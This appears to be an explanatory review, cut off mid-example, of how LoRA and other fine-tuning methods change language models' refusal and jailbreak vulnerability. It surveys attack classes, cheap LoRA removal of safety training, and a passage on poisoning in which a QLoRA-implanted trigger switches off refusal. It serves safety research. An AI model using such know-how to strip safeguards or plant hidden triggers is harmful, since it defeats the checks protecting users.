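# How LoRA and other fine-tuning methods change a language model's vulnerability to jailbreak attacks

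## Fine-tuning, refusal and jailbreaks: the background

Fine-tuning trains an existing language model further, usually on a modest set of examples and for one purpose, such as answering legal questions or writing in a company's style. Many fine-tuned models start as chat models that their developers have trained to refuse harmful requests. Fine-tuning can weaken that refusal, even when the new examples are harmless. It can also change how well the model resists jailbreaks, which are inputs designed to get a harmful answer from a model that would otherwise refuse. Low-rank adaptation (LoRA), a popular fine-tuning method that needs relatively few computing resources, restricts how the model's weights can change, which may or may not affect safety.

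### How a chat model comes to refuse

Developers first train a language model on a very large body of writing to predict the next token (a word or a piece of one). At that stage, the model may continue a request for dangerous instructions much as it would any other text. It learns to refuse in a later stage, called alignment. In instruction tuning, developers train the model on requests paired with good replies, and the good reply to a harmful request is a refusal. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare the model's answers, and training then makes the kind they prefer more likely. Meta used both methods on Llama-2-7b-Chat, a seven-billion-parameter model with public weights. Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023), in *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*, point out that such techniques build the safety rules into the weights but don't account for someone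 training those weights again.

Many people train safety-trained chat models further. Meta's guide to Llama 2 recommends fine-tuning for custom products, and OpenAI opened a paid service that let customers fine-tune GPT-3.5 Turbo without seeing its weights. A customer could instead put instructions and examples in every prompt, but fine-tuning often gives better and more consistent results and keeps prompts short. *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes research institutes and individual developers turning general models into domain experts, programming assistants and autonomous agents at fairly low cost. The starting model is the safety-trained chat model that such a user fine-tunes.

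### Full fine-tuning and LoRA

Full fine-tuning may change every weight. Qi and colleagues write each training example as a system prompt s (the standing instructions), a user's message u and the reply a that the model should give. With θ for the starting model's weights, training looks for the change Δθ that minimises

−Σᵢ log p(aᵢ | sᵢ, uᵢ; θ + Δθ),

which is to say, the change that makes the wanted replies most probable. Refusal appears nowhere in this sum unless some of the examples are refusals. A change that improves the replies and happens to damage refusal incurs no penalty.

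The cost of full fine-tuning lies in the size of Δθ, which has as many entries as the model has weights. Every customised copy is as large as the original, and common optimisers also keep running averages for each weight during training. Hu, Shen and colleagues (2021), in *LoRA*, proposed to freeze the original weights and train a much smaller object that stands for the change. For a weight matrix W₀ with d rows and k columns, the new matrix is

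W = W₀ + (α/r)BA,

where B has d rows and r columns, A has r rows and k columns, and r, the rank, is far smaller than d or k. Training changes only A and B. A starts with random entries and B with zeros, so the product is zero at first and the model begins exactly as it was. The constant α sets the scale of the update; with the usual optimiser, tuning it has roughly the effect of tuning the learning rate.

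When the update is applied to an input x, A turns x into r numbers, and B uses those numbers as weights to combine its r columns. The update can therefore shift the layer's output in at most r independent directions, whatever the training data. It can still change every entry of W, and a low rank does not limit the size of those changes.

LoRA trains far fewer parameters than full fine-tuning. *Bayesian Low-rank Adaptation for Large Language Models* (2023) gives the number of trained parameters per matrix as the rank times the sum of the matrix's input and output sizes. For a 4096 by 4096 matrix at rank 8, that is 8 × (4096 + 4096) = 65,536 parameters, or about 0.4% of the 16,777,216 entries in the full matrix. On GPT-3, which has 175 billion parameters, Hu and colleagues cut the file saved for each task from 350 gigabytes to 35 megabytes. They had guessed that the weight change needed for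 a new task has a low "intrinsic rank", and on their tasks a rank of one or two was sometimes enough.

After training, a user can add (α/r)BA to W₀ and store the sum. The merged model is the same size as the original and runs just as fast, and anyone with its weights can compute gradients through it as they could with a fully fine-tuned model. Hu and colleagues note that LoRA can make roughly the same range of changes as full fine-tuning if it is applied to all the weight matrices, the rank is as high as the matrices allow, and the bias terms are trained too, so the two methods differ more in degree than in kind.

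Two studies that use LoRA may also have trained quite different parts of the model, so a reader has to check which. Hu and colleagues applied LoRA only to the attention weights, the part of a transformer that mixes information between tokens. Dettmers, Pagnoni and colleagues (2023) found in *QLoRA* that this did not match full fine-tuning on a seven-billion-parameter LLaMA model, and that matching it required LoRA matrices on all the linear layers. The rank made no difference to the quality of the answers. These findings concern task quality, and refusal might behave differently.

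### Other parameter-efficient methods

LoRA is one of the parameter-efficient fine-tuning (PEFT) methods, which train only a small number of selected or added parameters. *Parameter efficient fine-tuning methods*, a page from Hugging Face, which maintains the most widely used PEFT software library, says these methods use less memory and often less computation, produce add-ons that users can swap quickly, and cause less forgetting of prior knowledge. The last advantage is relevant to safety. If a model can forget refusal, a method that causes less forgetting should preserve more of it, though this needs testing.

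**QLoRA** applies LoRA to a compressed model. Dettmers and colleagues store the frozen weights in 4-bit form and train only the LoRA matrices, which stay in 16-bit form. Gradients pass through the compressed weights to reach the matrices. This reduces the memory needed to fine-tune a model of 65 billion parameters from more than 780 gigabytes to under 48, which fits on one professional graphics card. Compression also alters the model slightly, so a difference between QLoRA and full fine-tuning may come from the compression, from LoRA, or from both.

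**AdaLoRA** (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2023) gives some weight matrices a higher rank than others. It writes the update as PΛQ, where Λ is a diagonal matrix with one scale factor for each direction, and trains all three parts. To choose the ranks, it scores the directions by importance across the whole model during training and sets the scale factors of the least important to zero.

**IA3**, introduced in *Few-Shot Parameter-Efficient Fine-Tuning is Better and Cheaper than In-Context Learning* (Liu, Tam and colleagues, 2022), trains vectors that scale signals inside the model, without adding matrices. These signals are the keys and values of the attention layers and the inner activations of the feed-forward layers. The vectors start at one, which leaves the model unchanged. *Scaling Down to Scale Up* (2023) reports that IA3 trained about 0.02% of the parameters in a three-billion-parameter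 model, a sixteenth as many as LoRA.

**Prompt tuning** leaves the network's weights unchanged. *The Power of Scale for Parameter-Efficient Prompt Tuning* (Lester, Al-Rfou and Constant, 2021) trains a few vectors that are placed before the embeddings of the user's text and need not correspond to any word. For an 11-billion-parameter model, five such vectors contain 20,480 numbers. Prefix tuning, an earlier method, trains similar vectors at every layer.

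**P-tuning** also trains input vectors, but in *GPT Understands, Too*, Liu, Zheng and colleagues (2021) produce them with a small auxiliary network that they also train, and can place the vectors between parts of the input. They froze the language model in one set of tests and trained it together with the vectors in another. Only the frozen version is parameter-efficient, and current software uses that version. Hugging Face's *Prompt-based methods* describes P-tuning, prompt tuning and prefix tuning as all keeping the pretrained parameters frozen.

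Deleting the trained vectors from a prompt-tuned model restores the starting model, including its refusal behavior. Removing the matrices from a LoRA model does the same, unless someone has merged them into the original weights and kept no copy of the original. But the vectors or matrices are active when the model is in use, so safety depends on how the combination responds.

### Measuring refusal and its failure

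The simplest test is a plain request, meaning a harmful request with no disguise. A jailbreak alters the request, for instance with a fictional frame, a rewording or a string of characters found by computer search, to try to get an answer where the plain request would get a refusal. Researchers usually report the attack success rate (ASR), the share of harmful requests for which the attack obtains an answer judged harmful. An ASR is hard to interpret without a baseline, which is the same share for plain requests. If a fine-tuned model answers 30% of plain harmful requests, an attack with an ASR of 35% has added little.

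The judge of a model's answers may be a list of stock phrases that mark a refusal, a trained classifier, or another language model working from written criteria. Qi and colleagues gave GPT-4 the usage policy, the request and the answer, and asked for a score from 1 to 5. Their harmfulness rate counts only answers that scored 5, meaning they both violated the policy and carried out the request. With the scores reduced to harmful or harmless, GPT-4 agreed well with human raters (a Cohen's kappa of 0.79, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance), though judges do make errors.

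The choice of requests and judge can change a result substantially. Qi and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-2-7b-Chat on Alpaca, a public collection of everyday instructions and replies, and found a harmfulness rate of 16.1% on their own 330 requests with GPT-4 as judge. The same model's ASR was 5.2% on AdvBench, a public set of 520 harmful instructions, with a phrase list as judge. Both figures are valid, but they measure different things, so a reader who compared 16% from one study with 5% from another could mistake a difference in measurement for a difference between fine-tuning methods.

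### What the attacker can see

Researchers sort jailbreaks by the access they require. Wu, Li and colleagues (2025), in *A Comprehensive Security Analysis of Jailbreak Resilience in GPT and DeepSeek Models*, call an attack white-box when the attacker sees some or all of the model's parameters, gradients and intermediate activations. Gradients are the most useful to an attacker because they indicate which changes to a prompt would make a harmful answer more probable. In a black-box attack, the attacker can only send prompts and read the answers. Black-box attacks include jailbreaks that people write by hand and automated ones, such as PAIR and TAP, in which a second language model drafts and revises the prompts.

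Grey-box is a looser term for attacks between white-box and black-box. It fits an attacker who can read the probabilities that the model assigns to possible next tokens, which some commercial services have returned on request, but who has neither weights nor gradients. Usage is not settled. Wu and colleagues have no separate class for attacks that use output probabilities and classify them as white-box, although these attacks need no gradients. The same applies to an attack that searches by trial and error, keeping whichever prompt lowers the model's loss on a target answer. The label "white-box" therefore does not establish that the attacker used gradients, and a study that compares gradient attacks with prompt attacks has to check what information each attack used.

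An attacker may also have more access to the starting model than to models fine-tuned from it. If a company fine-tunes a public model and keeps the new weights private, an attacker can download the public model, use its gradients to compute a jailbreak prompt, and use that prompt unchanged on the company's version. This transfer attack is white-box for the public model and black-box for the company's version.

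Wu and colleagues also count fine-tuning itself as a white-box jailbreak, since someone with access to the weights can retrain a model to comply. This literature therefore treats fine-tuning both as an attack and as an ordinary product decision, made for reasons unrelated to safety, that may leave the model easier or harder to attack by other means. The first papers on the subject, published in 2023, covered both.

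### The findings of 2023

Qi and colleagues report that fine-tuning Llama-2-7b-Chat and GPT-3.5 Turbo on small amounts of deliberately harmful data removed most of both models' refusals. More surprisingly, the models also became more harmful when fine-tuned with no bad intent. After one pass through Alpaca, the harmfulness rate on plain requests rose from 5.5% to 31.8% for GPT-3.5 Turbo and from 0.3% to 16.1% for Llama. Dolly, a collection of instructions and replies written by employees of the software company Databricks, raised it from 4.5% to 23.9% for GPT-3.5 Turbo and from 0.6% to 12.1% for Llama. Training Llama on questions about images, to give it vision, raised its rate from zero to 18.8%. The system prompt was the same before and after training in each comparison, so it cannot explain the increases.

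Before training, Qi and colleagues removed the safety-related examples they found in the "benign" datasets, 1,902 from Alpaca and 387 from Dolly, to imitate a user who takes no precautions. The unfiltered datasets might do less damage. When the researchers mixed safety examples into the Alpaca data, the rate for GPT-3.5 Turbo fell from 31.8% to around 20%, still well above its level before fine-tuning.

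They also ran an early comparison on Llama of LoRA, prefix tuning and LLaMA-Adapter, another small trained add-on. The figures are harmfulness rates on plain requests.

| Fine-tuning method | After Alpaca | After openly harmful data |
|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 0.3% | 0.3% |
| Full fine-tuning | 16.1% | 80.0% |
| LoRA | 25.2% | 80.6% |
| LLaMA-Adapter | 26.4% | 67.6% |
| Prefix tuning | 24.8% | 42.4% |

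On Alpaca, all three parameter-efficient methods weakened safety more than full fine-tuning did, although methods that forget less would be expected to do less harm. The settings alone could account for the gap, so the result does not show that these methods are more dangerous. Each method ran at its own recommended settings, and the LoRA run used a learning rate five times that of full fine-tuning and batches an eighth of the size. Elsewhere in the paper, Qi and colleagues show that higher learning rates and smaller batches generally worsen the loss of safety in full fine-tuning on the same data. On the harmful data, where they searched for the most effective settings for each method, LoRA and full fine-tuning did about equal harm. They conclude only that the problem exists under every method they tried, which the table supports.

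Lermen, Rogers-Smith and Ladish (2023), in *LoRA Fine-tuning Efficiently Undoes Safety Training in Llama 2-Chat 70B*, tested how cheaply someone could deliberately remove refusal from a large model. They applied LoRA to a compressed version of the 70-billion-parameter Llama 2-Chat, using one graphics card and less than $200. Refusals fell from 95% of the 783 requests in the main part of their benchmark to less than 1%, while scores on two standard tests of knowledge and common sense did not fall. A low-rank update is therefore enough to undo safety training when that is its purpose. The study does not show how LoRA affects refusal when nobody intends to remove it, or how LoRA compares with full fine-tuning, which Lermen and colleagues did not run.

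In tests on recent open models, Li and colleagues later confirmed that purely benign examples can compromise the safety of instruction-tuned models. The effectiveness of the attacks they tried depended heavily on the model. Research on the subject continues, including *Harmfulness Remains Linearly Decodable While Refusal Behavior Degrades under Benign Fine-Tuning* (November 2026).

### Two questions

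The first question is whether LoRA leaves a model more or less likely to give harmful answers than full fine-tuning does, and whether other parameter-efficient methods differ from both. The comparison assumes the same starting model, the same data and otherwise comparable training.

The second question is whether the answer depends on the attack, since a model that resists one kind may not resist another. When Wu and colleagues compared DeepSeek's models with OpenAI's GPT series, DeepSeek's held up relatively well against some automated, optimisation-based attacks and worse against prompts written by people. That comparison was between separate model families, so it doesn't show whether fine-tuning can produce a similar split within one family. Fine-tuning might, for instance, leave a model no weaker against gradient-based attacks but much weaker against reworded prompts, a difference between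 effects that statisticians call an interaction.

Changes in raw refusal percentages are a poor guide to how fine-tuning affects vulnerability to jailbreaks, as a side result from Lermen and colleagues illustrates. On plain AdvBench requests, the original Llama 2-Chat models almost always refused, while the LoRA-trained 70B version refused about 1% of the time, a drop of nearly 100 percentage points. Under a simple prompt-based jailbreak, the original models refused only 35 to 55% of the time, and the LoRA-trained 7B and 70B versions never refused. Fine-tuning lowered the refusal rate by about half as many points under the jailbreak because the jailbreak had already removed about half of the refusals.

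## Which comparison shows an effect of the fine-tuning method

Suppose someone fine-tunes a chat model with LoRA and finds that it then refuses fewer harmful requests. This result from one model and one training run doesn't yet show an effect of LoRA itself, because full fine-tuning on the same examples might have reduced refusals by as much or more.

Comparing a fine-tuned model with its starting model measures the combined effect of the data, the training objective, the optimiser settings and the method. Comparing LoRA with full fine-tuning on the same data can isolate the effect of the low-rank restriction, provided that little else differs. Comparing LoRA with other parameter-efficient methods can show how these methods rank against each other, but not how they compare with full fine-tuning. Much of the apparent disagreement about LoRA's safety arises because people often quote a result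 from one of these comparisons as though it came from another.

### A fine-tuned model against its starting model

Li and colleagues trained two small chat models with LoRA for one pass through 5,000 Alpaca examples, and tested each model on 100 harmful requests before and after training. Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct refused 82% of the requests before training and 95% afterwards. Qwen3-4B-Instruct's refusal rate fell from 100% to 99%. In a second experiment, 5% of the training data consisted of harmful questions with harmful answers, and after LoRA training the two models refused only 4% and 6% of requests.

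Fine-tuning the same Llama model with LoRA was followed by a rise of 13 points in one case and a fall of 78 in the other, so LoRA has no fixed effect on refusal. The rise is probably real for that fine-tuned model, since the sampling error on 100 requests is about nine points. But Li and colleagues don't report how much the results vary across fine-tuning runs, and another random seed might have produced a smaller rise or none.

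The rise seems to contradict Qi and colleagues, who found that LoRA training on Alpaca made Llama-2-7b-Chat much more harmful. Several differences could explain this:

- Llama-2-7b-Chat gave almost no harmful answers at the start, so training could hardly make it safer. Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct had 18 points to gain.
- Qi and colleagues had filtered the safety-related examples out of Alpaca. If Li and colleagues drew their 5,000 at random from the unfiltered collection, they would have kept about 180 such examples, some of which probably taught refusal.
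- Li and colleagues trained on about a tenth as much data.
- Li and colleagues counted refusals, while Qi and colleagues counted answers that fully carried out a harmful request. A confused or useless answer is neither.

The baseline refusal rate also depends on the test set. In another experiment by Li and colleagues, Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct without further fine-tuning refused 74% of 50 requests from AdvBench, eight percentage points lower than on the other set.

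In that other experiment, Li and colleagues reproduced a published attack that removes refusal by full fine-tuning on harmless examples. It cut the refusal rate from 74% to 6% for the Llama model and from 100% to 22% for the Qwen model. Comparing these figures with the benign LoRA result does not show that LoRA preserves refusal while full fine-tuning destroys it, because the attackers designed their training to erase refusal, whereas the LoRA run was ordinary instruction tuning. A fair comparison of the methods would need full fine-tuning on the same 5,000 Alpaca examples, which the experiment did not include.

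In a much larger experiment, *Efficiency vs. Alignment* (Taraghi, Pequignot and colleagues, 2025), fine-tuning did not consistently raise or lower safety. The researchers fine-tuned four chat models of seven to eight billion parameters on benign conversations. They used four parameter-efficient methods and six combinations of dataset, objective, learning rate and number of passes, with three runs of each configuration. They then gave the models the 330 harmful requests from Qi and colleagues and used the classifier Llama Guard 2 to judge the answers. Across the 235 models they analysed, the share of safe answers fell by an average of 2.6 percentage points, which was not statistically significant.

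The results behind that average differed greatly between starting models. Llama-3-8B-Instruct gave safe answers to 94% of the requests before training and changed little. Mistral-7B-Instruct started at 55%, and its rate rose or fell a lot depending on the method. Only Gemma-7B-it became significantly less safe on average. When Taraghi and colleagues trained the same four models on programming exercises instead, overall safety did fall significantly.

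The researchers also trained 29 models that they left out of the 235. Ten could not generate text properly, and 19 had lost so much conversational ability that nobody would deploy them. Leaving them out makes sense for someone choosing a usable model, but it could hide the worst losses of safety, as Taraghi and colleagues acknowledge.

### LoRA against full fine-tuning

Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *The Art of (Mis)alignment*, used both LoRA and full fine-tuning to train four chat models on the same 390 harmful questions with harmful answers. They then tested the models on 1,900 other questions, and three classifiers voted on whether each answer was harmful. The table gives the share of answers judged harmful.

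| Starting model | Before training | Full fine-tuning | LoRA | QLoRA | AdaLoRA | IA3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 35% | 74% | 74% | 68% | 76% | 52% |
| Mistral-7B | 53% | 79% | 78% | 76% | 73% | 56% |
| GLM-4-9B | 25% | 80% | 75% | 64% | 49% | 34% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 2% | 51% | 9% | 11% | 2% | 2% |
| Average | 29% | 71% | 59% | 55% | 50% | 36% |

On average, models fine-tuned with LoRA gave harmful answers 12 percentage points less often than fully fine-tuned models, but almost all of that gap comes from Gemma-2. Without Gemma-2, the average rates are 76% for LoRA and 78% for full fine-tuning.

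A rank-16 update can remove Gemma-2's refusals, although the ordinary LoRA run by Zhang and colleagues failed to do so. They also trained LoRA matrices of the same rank with ORPO (odds ratio preference optimisation), which makes a preferred answer more probable and a rejected one less so. With harmful answers as the preferred ones, ORPO brought Gemma-2 to 80% harmful answers. The ordinary run may have failed because of its objective, too little training or too low a learning rate. Zhang and colleagues list one learning rate for all their supervised methods and no separate one for full fine-tuning, so optimiser settings are hard to rule out as the cause.

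Yoon, Jeung and colleagues (2026), in *Few-Shot Truly Benign DPO Attack for Jailbreaking LLMs*, found a gap in the opposite direction. They studied attacks that weaken refusal by training the model on data with no harmful content. On Llama-3.1 8B, their own attack reached an ASR of 84.6% with LoRA and 63.3% with full fine-tuning, on 300 harmful requests with five sampled answers to each. An earlier published attack reached 64.0% with LoRA and 23.7% with full fine-tuning.

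A third attack succeeded 10.0% of the time after LoRA, 3.7% after full fine-tuning, and 11.3% on the starting model. LoRA therefore left the model about as safe against this attack as before, while full fine-tuning seems to have made it safer. Reporting only that the attack succeeded almost three times as often with LoRA as with full fine-tuning would be accurate, but would wrongly suggest that LoRA made the model more vulnerable.

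The reason LoRA did worse is unclear, because Yoon and colleagues give one learning rate for all their open-weight models and no LoRA settings. If LoRA ran at a higher learning rate than full fine-tuning, as is common, the rate could explain the gap. If both used the same rate, the result would be more surprising, because LoRA usually changes the weights less at a given rate. Sampling five answers to each request reduces the noise in measuring one trained model, but it doesn't measure how much a second training run would differ.

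The direct comparisons conflict. LoRA did more harm than full fine-tuning in Yoon and colleagues' experiments and in Qi and colleagues' Alpaca runs. It did about equal harm on Qi and colleagues' openly harmful data and on three of Zhang and colleagues' four models, but much less on Gemma-2. None of these studies matched the two methods closely enough to show that the low-rank restriction caused the difference.

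### LoRA against other parameter-efficient methods

Taraghi and colleagues compared LoRA, IA3, prompt tuning and P-tuning with one another, but not with full fine-tuning. They conclude that LoRA and IA3 tend to preserve or improve safety and that prompt tuning and P-tuning tend to reduce it. IA3 did significantly better than both prompt-based methods. LoRA did significantly better than P-tuning, but its difference from prompt tuning was not significant.

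The paper's summary also describes significant safety gains for LoRA and IA3 over the starting models. The test results support this for IA3, but LoRA's gain narrowly missed statistical significance (p = 0.059, against a threshold of 0.05). The claim that LoRA did less damage than P-tuning has better support than the claim that it made models safer.

Taraghi and colleagues then varied each method's settings on one dataset, UltraFeedback. The figures below are average percentage-point changes in the share of safe answers.

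| Method | Smallest setting | Middle setting | Largest setting |
|---|---|---|---|
| LoRA (rank 4, 8, 16) | +4.9 | +6.1 | +7.1 |
| Prompt tuning (20, 50, 100 vectors) | −6.3 | −8.2 | −13.2 |
| P-tuning (20, 50, 100 vectors) | −15.3 | +2.3 | +2.6 |

LoRA stays ahead at every setting, which supports the ranking. But P-tuning goes from the worst result in the table to a small gain when the number of trained vectors rises from 20 to 50. A test with only 50 vectors would not have shown that P-tuning harms safety on this dataset. None of the safety differences between settings was statistically significant, so the trend for LoRA's rank may also be noise.

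The choice of judge matters less in this comparison. Taraghi and colleagues also used GPT-4.1 to judge 19,800 of the same answers, and the methods ranked in the same order as with Llama Guard 2. GPT-4.1 labeled 15.8% of answers unsafe after LoRA, 21.1% after IA3, 28.5% after prompt tuning and 32.5% after P-tuning.

IA3 also had little effect when the training data was harmful. In the experiment by Zhang and colleagues, it raised the average share of harmful answers from 29% to only 36%, and the result changed little whether they used one example from each of 13 harmful categories or 30. LoRA needed the least data of the methods they tried. One example per category made every model except Gemma-2 markedly less safe. AdaLoRA needed more data. It did considerable damage with 30 examples per category (390 in total) but only a little with a second harmful dataset of 100.

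IA3 may protect refusal, but it is also possible that fine-tuning hardly changed the IA3 models. IA3's scale factors start at 1, and optimisers in the widely used Adam family change each trained number by at most roughly the learning rate per step. Most of Taraghi and colleagues' settings used a learning rate of 2 × 10⁻⁵, and one pass covered about 20,800 examples. With batches of eight, that is 2,600 steps, enough to move a scale factor from 1 to about 1.05 if every step went in the same direction. With one choice of layers, IA3 left all four of their measures of social bias unchanged to three decimal places, as expected if the model had barely changed. However, one of the four changed by 0.085 with another choice of layers.

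The low learning rate could also explain some of the damage from prompt tuning. By default, the Hugging Face library starts the trained vectors at random values. If training barely moves them, the model receives 20 or 100 nearly meaningless vectors before every request. More vectors would then do more harm, which matches the table. Taraghi and colleagues suggest testing other ways of initialising the vectors. They also ran some models at a learning rate of 10⁻³ and found no consistent effect on safety. This is some evidence against the explanation, but the test pooled all four methods.

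A comparison that measures only safety can't show that a fine-tuning method protects refusal, because a method that leaves the model unchanged would also preserve it. To credit IA3 with protecting refusal, an experimenter would have to show that the model had also learned the fine-tuning task.

### The same objective can make a model safer or less safe

The choice of training objective adds a further difference between studies. Supervised fine-tuning raises the probability of one wanted reply to each request. Preference methods use a pair of replies, a preferred one y⁺ and a rejected one y⁻. DPO (direct preference optimisation) minimises

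−log σ(β[log p(y⁺|x)/p₀(y⁺|x) − log p(y⁻|x)/p₀(y⁻|x)]),

where x is the request, p₀ gives the starting model's probabilities, β is a constant and σ is the logistic function. The loss falls as the model favours y⁺ over y⁻ more strongly than the starting model did. ORPO keeps the supervised loss on y⁺ and adds a term that compares the odds of the two replies, without reference to the starting model.

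Whether preference training makes a model safer depends on which reply in each pair is the rejected one, y⁻. Training makes harmful answers less likely if y⁻ is a harmful answer, but swapping the two replies reverses the effect and makes refusals less likely.

*Objective Matters* (Vennemeyer, Pandey and colleagues, 2026) compared six fine-tuning objectives using the same data, LoRA settings, learning rate and batch size. Most of the experiments trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on school mathematics, and safety was measured with five prompt-based jailbreaks rather than plain requests. After 25,000 to 50,000 tokens of training, ASRs were similar across objectives. From 200,000 tokens onward, they diverged, rising most steeply with supervised training and DPO. ORPO was the safest at high token counts, with an ASR of 8.7% after 800,000 tokens.

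ORPO was the most harmful of Zhang and colleagues' parameter-efficient runs, with an average of 75% harmful answers. This is compatible with Vennemeyer and colleagues' result, because Zhang and colleagues' preference pairs favoured harmful answers, while Vennemeyer and colleagues' pairs favoured safe ones. ORPO appears to teach effectively whichever behaviour the pairs favour.

The evidence that the training objective itself matters is weaker than the title suggests. Averaged over all training budgets and all five jailbreaks, ORPO had the lowest ASR on the mathematics data, at 6.8%. But ordinary supervised training came second, at 8.5%, and a method that penalises departures from the starting model had the highest, at 11.5%. On the legal and cybersecurity data, all six objectives fell between 11.2% and 12.4%, with margins of error of nearly two percentage points. The ranking depends on the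 jailbreak and the length of training.

Results differ even more between studies that used DPO. Zhang and colleagues and Yoon and colleagues both used it with LoRA on Llama-3.1 8B, with refusals as the rejected answers. Zhang and colleagues used harmful answers as the preferred answers, and the share of harmful answers rose from 35% to only 41%. Yoon and colleagues used helpful answers to harmless requests instead, and their ASR rose from 11% to 85%. The studies also differed in their optimiser settings and tests, and the published results don't show which of these differences was responsible.

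Comparing one study's LoRA result with another's full fine-tuning result mixes the effect of the method with the effects of all these other differences. The data alone can have a larger effect than the method, as the 5% of harmful examples did in Li and colleagues' experiment. Datasets also affect how well models resist gradient-based attacks.

### What a fair comparison holds fixed

To isolate the effect of the fine-tuning method, experimenters would start every run from the same checkpoint and use the same examples, objective and numerical precision. They would also test every model with the same harmful requests, judge and sampling settings. Taraghi and colleagues sampled one answer per request with almost no randomness, whereas Yoon and colleagues sampled five with much more randomness, so the same model could score differently in the two studies.

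If one method's runs use a different chat template from the others, in training or testing, the comparison will partly measure the effect of the template. A chat template is the fixed format that marks where the system prompt, the user's message and the model's reply begin. Safety training uses a particular template, and a model may refuse less reliably outside it. Taraghi and colleagues tested each model with the template of its starting model, and they cite earlier work in which the template affected safety after fine-tuning.

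The amount of training is harder to equalise. Qi and colleagues' LoRA run used smaller batches than their full fine-tuning run, so it took eight times as many steps per pass through the data. It also used a higher learning rate. Matching the number of steps and the learning rate would not equalise the amount of training, because the same learning rate has different effects in the two methods.

A rough calculation shows the size of the problem. Early in training, an Adam-type optimiser at learning rate η can move each weight by up to about ηT in T steps of full fine-tuning. Under LoRA, the same movement happens to the entries of B, and the model only feels it after multiplication by A, whose entries are small random numbers. Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Does Low Rank Adaptation Lead to Lower Robustness against Training-Time Attacks?*, give their variance in standard software as 1/(3k),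 where k is the size of the layer's input. A typical entry of the update (α/r)BA is then smaller than in full fine-tuning by a factor of about

α/√(3kr).

For k = 4096 and the settings of Vennemeyer and colleagues (r = 16, α = 32), this ratio is 0.07, so with the same learning rate and number of steps, LoRA would at first change a typical weight by about 7% as much as full fine-tuning does. The gap narrows once A has moved away from its starting values. If such a LoRA model kept more of its refusals than a fully fine-tuned one, this might simply be because it had received less training.

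An experimenter could instead train both models until they perform equally well on the intended task, and then compare refusal. This is closer to what a user wants to know, since users fine-tune to reach some level of performance. Invented figures show how the conclusion can change:

| Run (invented figures) | Steps | Task score | Refusal of plain requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full fine-tuning | 500 | 70% | 90% |
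| Full fine-tuning | 1,000 | 75% | 80% |
| LoRA, same learning rate | 1,000 | 70% | 88% |
| LoRA, ten times the learning rate | 1,000 | 75% | 80% |

LoRA looks eight points safer than full fine-tuning when both use the same number of steps and the same learning rate. Full fine-tuning looks two points safer when both reach a task score of 70%. There is no difference at a task score of 75%, with a learning rate suited to each method. All three results are correct. The first shows what happens if a user changes only the method in an existing script, and the other two show how much refusals decline when a model is trained to a modest or a higher level of performance.

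In real results, too, the choice of comparison can change which method looks safer. After 800,000 tokens of mathematics training, Vennemeyer and colleagues' ORPO model had an ASR of 8.7% and solved 60.0% of the problems. Another model was trained with inoculation prompting, which adds explicit requests for bad behaviour to some training prompts so that the model does not learn to behave that way without being asked. It had an ASR of 9.3% and solved 73.5%. ORPO was therefore very slightly safer after the same amount of training. At equal accuracy, inoculation prompting would probably be safer, because it could have reached 60.0% with less training.

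Matching models on task performance requires a task with a meaningful score, which fine-tuning on harmful answers lacks because the task itself is to produce harmful answers. Two models can also reach the same score with very different side effects on other abilities. The most informative design would train models with each method at several learning rates, save them at several points during training, and plot refusal of harmful requests against task performance. One method is safer in practice if its models refuse more harmful requests than the other's at the same task performance, across the range of performance that users want.

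Such a study also needs several fine-tuning runs for each method and more than one starting model. In Zhang and colleagues' averages, most of the gap between LoRA and full fine-tuning came from a single model. They would have found LoRA far safer if they had tested only Gemma-2, but no difference if they had tested only Llama-3.1.

### Poisoning during training

Some papers on whether LoRA is "robust" study data poisoning rather than jailbreaks. A jailbreak attacks a model in use, after training has finished. In poisoning, the attacker tampers with the training data before or during fine-tuning. Untargeted poisoning is meant to make the model generally worse at its task, while a backdoor makes it misbehave only when the input contains a chosen trigger.

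Liang and colleagues study poisoning. They find that LoRA resists backdoors better than full fine-tuning but suffers more from untargeted poisoning. Their theory uses the neural tangent kernel, which measures how similar the gradients of two examples are, and so how far training on one changes the output for the other. For a single layer with inputs h and h′, they derive

K_LoRA = K_full + hᵀ(AᵀA − I)h′.

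With the standard starting values, AᵀA has r eigenvalues near one third, and the rest are zero. Subtracting the identity matrix I makes them all negative, so each example has less influence under LoRA. Liang and colleagues argue that the model therefore has less capacity to learn an extra rule tied to a trigger. They also argue that this lower capacity makes its decisions cruder, so mislabelled examples reduce its accuracy more. Their experiments with varying amounts of poisoned data agree with both predictions.

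The theory assumes an extremely wide network where only one layer differs between the methods. It also omits the scale factor α/r from the update BA. If α is twice the rank, a common choice, this factor multiplies the r nonzero eigenvalues by four and raises them above one, so LoRA is no longer less sensitive in those directions. Part of the predicted robustness may therefore be another effect of the learning rate and scale.

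Li and colleagues could not implant a backdoor with LoRA in models of one to four billion parameters that they were training to carry out operating-system commands, and had to use full fine-tuning. In a different experiment, however, they used QLoRA to implant a trigger that switches off refusal. With the trigger present, Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct complied with 82% of harmful requests and Qwen3-4B-Instruct with 56%. Both models refused every harmful request without the trigger, so a test that didn't include it would have missed the backdoor.

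## How a low-rank update can weaken or preserve refusal

Direct comparisons don't settle how the low-rank restriction affects safety. Another approach is to ask how a chat model produces a refusal and whether a low-rank update can interfere with that mechanism. This has led to two opposed arguments.

One argument says that a low-rank update preserves refusal:

1. A LoRA update can shift each layer's output in at most r directions, out of several thousand.
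2. A change this narrow leaves most of the model's behaviour intact.
3. Refusal is part of what it leaves intact.

The other says that a low-rank update is enough to damage refusal:

1. Refusal depends on one direction, or a few, in the model's internal signals.
2. A low-rank update can weaken the signal along those directions.
3. Ordinary fine-tuning pushes the update that way.

The arguments conflict only in their last premises. A change can be narrow and still hit the one thing that refusal needs.

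### A two-dimensional example

Suppose a layer receives a vector with two entries and passes it on unchanged, so its weight matrix W is the identity. The first entry represents the topic of the request and the second the strength of the refusal signal. The model refuses whenever the second entry of the output is above 1. A plain harmful request arrives as (1, 2). A jailbreak weakens the refusal signal, so the same request arrives as (1, 1.2), and the model still refuses.

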